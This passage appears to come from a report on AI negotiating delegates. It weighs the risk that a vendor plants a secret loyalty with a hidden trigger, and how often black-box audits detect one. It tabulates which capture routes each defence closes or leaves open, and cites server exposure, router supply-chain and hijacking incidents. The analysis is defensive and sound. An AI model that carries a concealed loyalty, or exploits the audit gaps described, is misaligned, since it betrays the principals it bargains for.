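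Tests might reveal a secret loyalty here, because the communities know one another's names and the mining company's. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who knew both the beneficiary and the trigger found the loyalty in 18 per cent of answers, compared with 4 to 8 per cent when they named other politicians. About 115 answers per name would usually be enough to tell 18 per cent from 6 per cent. A community that guessed the right name but not the trigger would need more answers, or might find nothing.

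A clause that lets any four communities reopen the settlement after five years would make the loss less permanent. It would also give anyone who later captured the delegates a chance to change the terms.

### What each defence closes and costs

The security risks are easy to underestimate. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a scan of the internet for machines running Ollama, a program people use to run open-weight models themselves. The Hacker News (2026) put the number of publicly exposed servers at 175,000. It also described criminals who search for such servers, check the quality of their answers and sell access to them. These criminals wanted computing power, but a server that strangers can use is not a safe place to keep a reservation value.

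Principals who mix vendors through a router run the risk that the router itself is compromised. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) reports that developers download LiteLLM, one such router, about 97 million times a month, and estimates that around 500,000 credentials were stolen in the March attack.

Self-hosting also leaves hijacking possible. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on that model, but attacks tailored to each model succeeded sooner against it than against the closed American models.

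| Defence | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open | Capability cost | Security cost | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the vendor at random | Choosing one vendor to attack in advance | Capture of the vendor drawn, or of all vendors through a common cause | The average gap to the best vendor | More accounts to guard, perhaps a shared router | Firms with many contracts |
| Review by a second vendor | Large tilts by one vendor | Tilts below the reviewer's threshold, missing clauses | Delay, and some good deals refused | A second possible leak, unless the reviewer sees only the draft | Nearly anyone, except for tiny purchases |
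| Median of three vendors | One vendor pushing the price beyond the other two proposals | Two captured vendors, biased wording | Two mediocre delegates can outvote the best | Three vendors may learn the secrets | Principals with a programmer |
| Self-hosting | The vendor reading secrets or changing the delegate | A loyalty in the base model, hijacking, a corrupt administrator | From nothing to about a tenth of the range | A server to guard | Anyone with an engineer and $2,000 to $450,000 for hardware |
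| Fine-tuning one's own copy | Biases the principal can name | Loyalties with an unknown trigger | Usually small, but bad examples can damage the model | Less resistance to harmful requests | Self-hosters with suitable examples |
| White-box audit | Tampering that leaves traces in parameters or records | Later changes, a bribed auditor | None | The auditor could leak the parameters | States, large buyers, associations |
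| Comparing vendors' results | A tilt across many deals | Rare triggers, one captor behind both vendors | A weaker vendor handles some of the work | Pooled prices could leak | Principals with hundreds of similar deals |

### Varying the risk and the damage

The 5 per cent risk and the *t* of 0.20 are guesses, so a principal should check whether other values would change its choice. The next table gives *pt*, the largest bargaining loss, as a share of the range, that would be worth accepting if switching removed the entire risk of capture.

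| Risk of capture | *t* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.20 | *t* = 0.50 | *t* = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With *c* at 0.05, the purchasing office has no reason to leave its best vendor at a risk of 1 or 5 per cent, however much damage capture does. At 20 per cent, it should leave if capture would cost more than a quarter of the range. The risk might be 50 per cent for a vendor whose delegate has just failed a test with a particular supplier's name. The office should then leave if *t* is more than 0.10, and choose another hosted vendor over self-hosting, because that loses no more in bargaining and needs no server. The value of the random test with a tenth of the contracts depends heavily on *p*. At a risk of 1 per cent, the test would save less than $6,000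 over five years and cost $25,000.

For a community with a *w* of 10, every figure in the table is ten times as large. If the hosted vendor's risk of capture is 5 per cent, the community should accept the weaker delegate if *t* is more than 0.10, and at 1 per cent only if *t* is more than 0.50. These thresholds assume that nobody could capture the weaker delegate. Self-hosting still has a 2 per cent risk, so *t* has to be more than 0.17 when the vendor's risk is 5 per cent. When the vendor's risk is 1 per cent, self-hosting is the riskier choice.

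A second vendor's review of the public draft is worthwhile across much more of the table. It costs a few dollars, adds some delay and reveals no secrets. Even at a 1 per cent risk and a *t* of 0.20, a review that stopped every tilt by a captured negotiator would be worth nearly 0.02 of the range to that community. A real reviewer would achieve less, but the community could keep its best negotiator.
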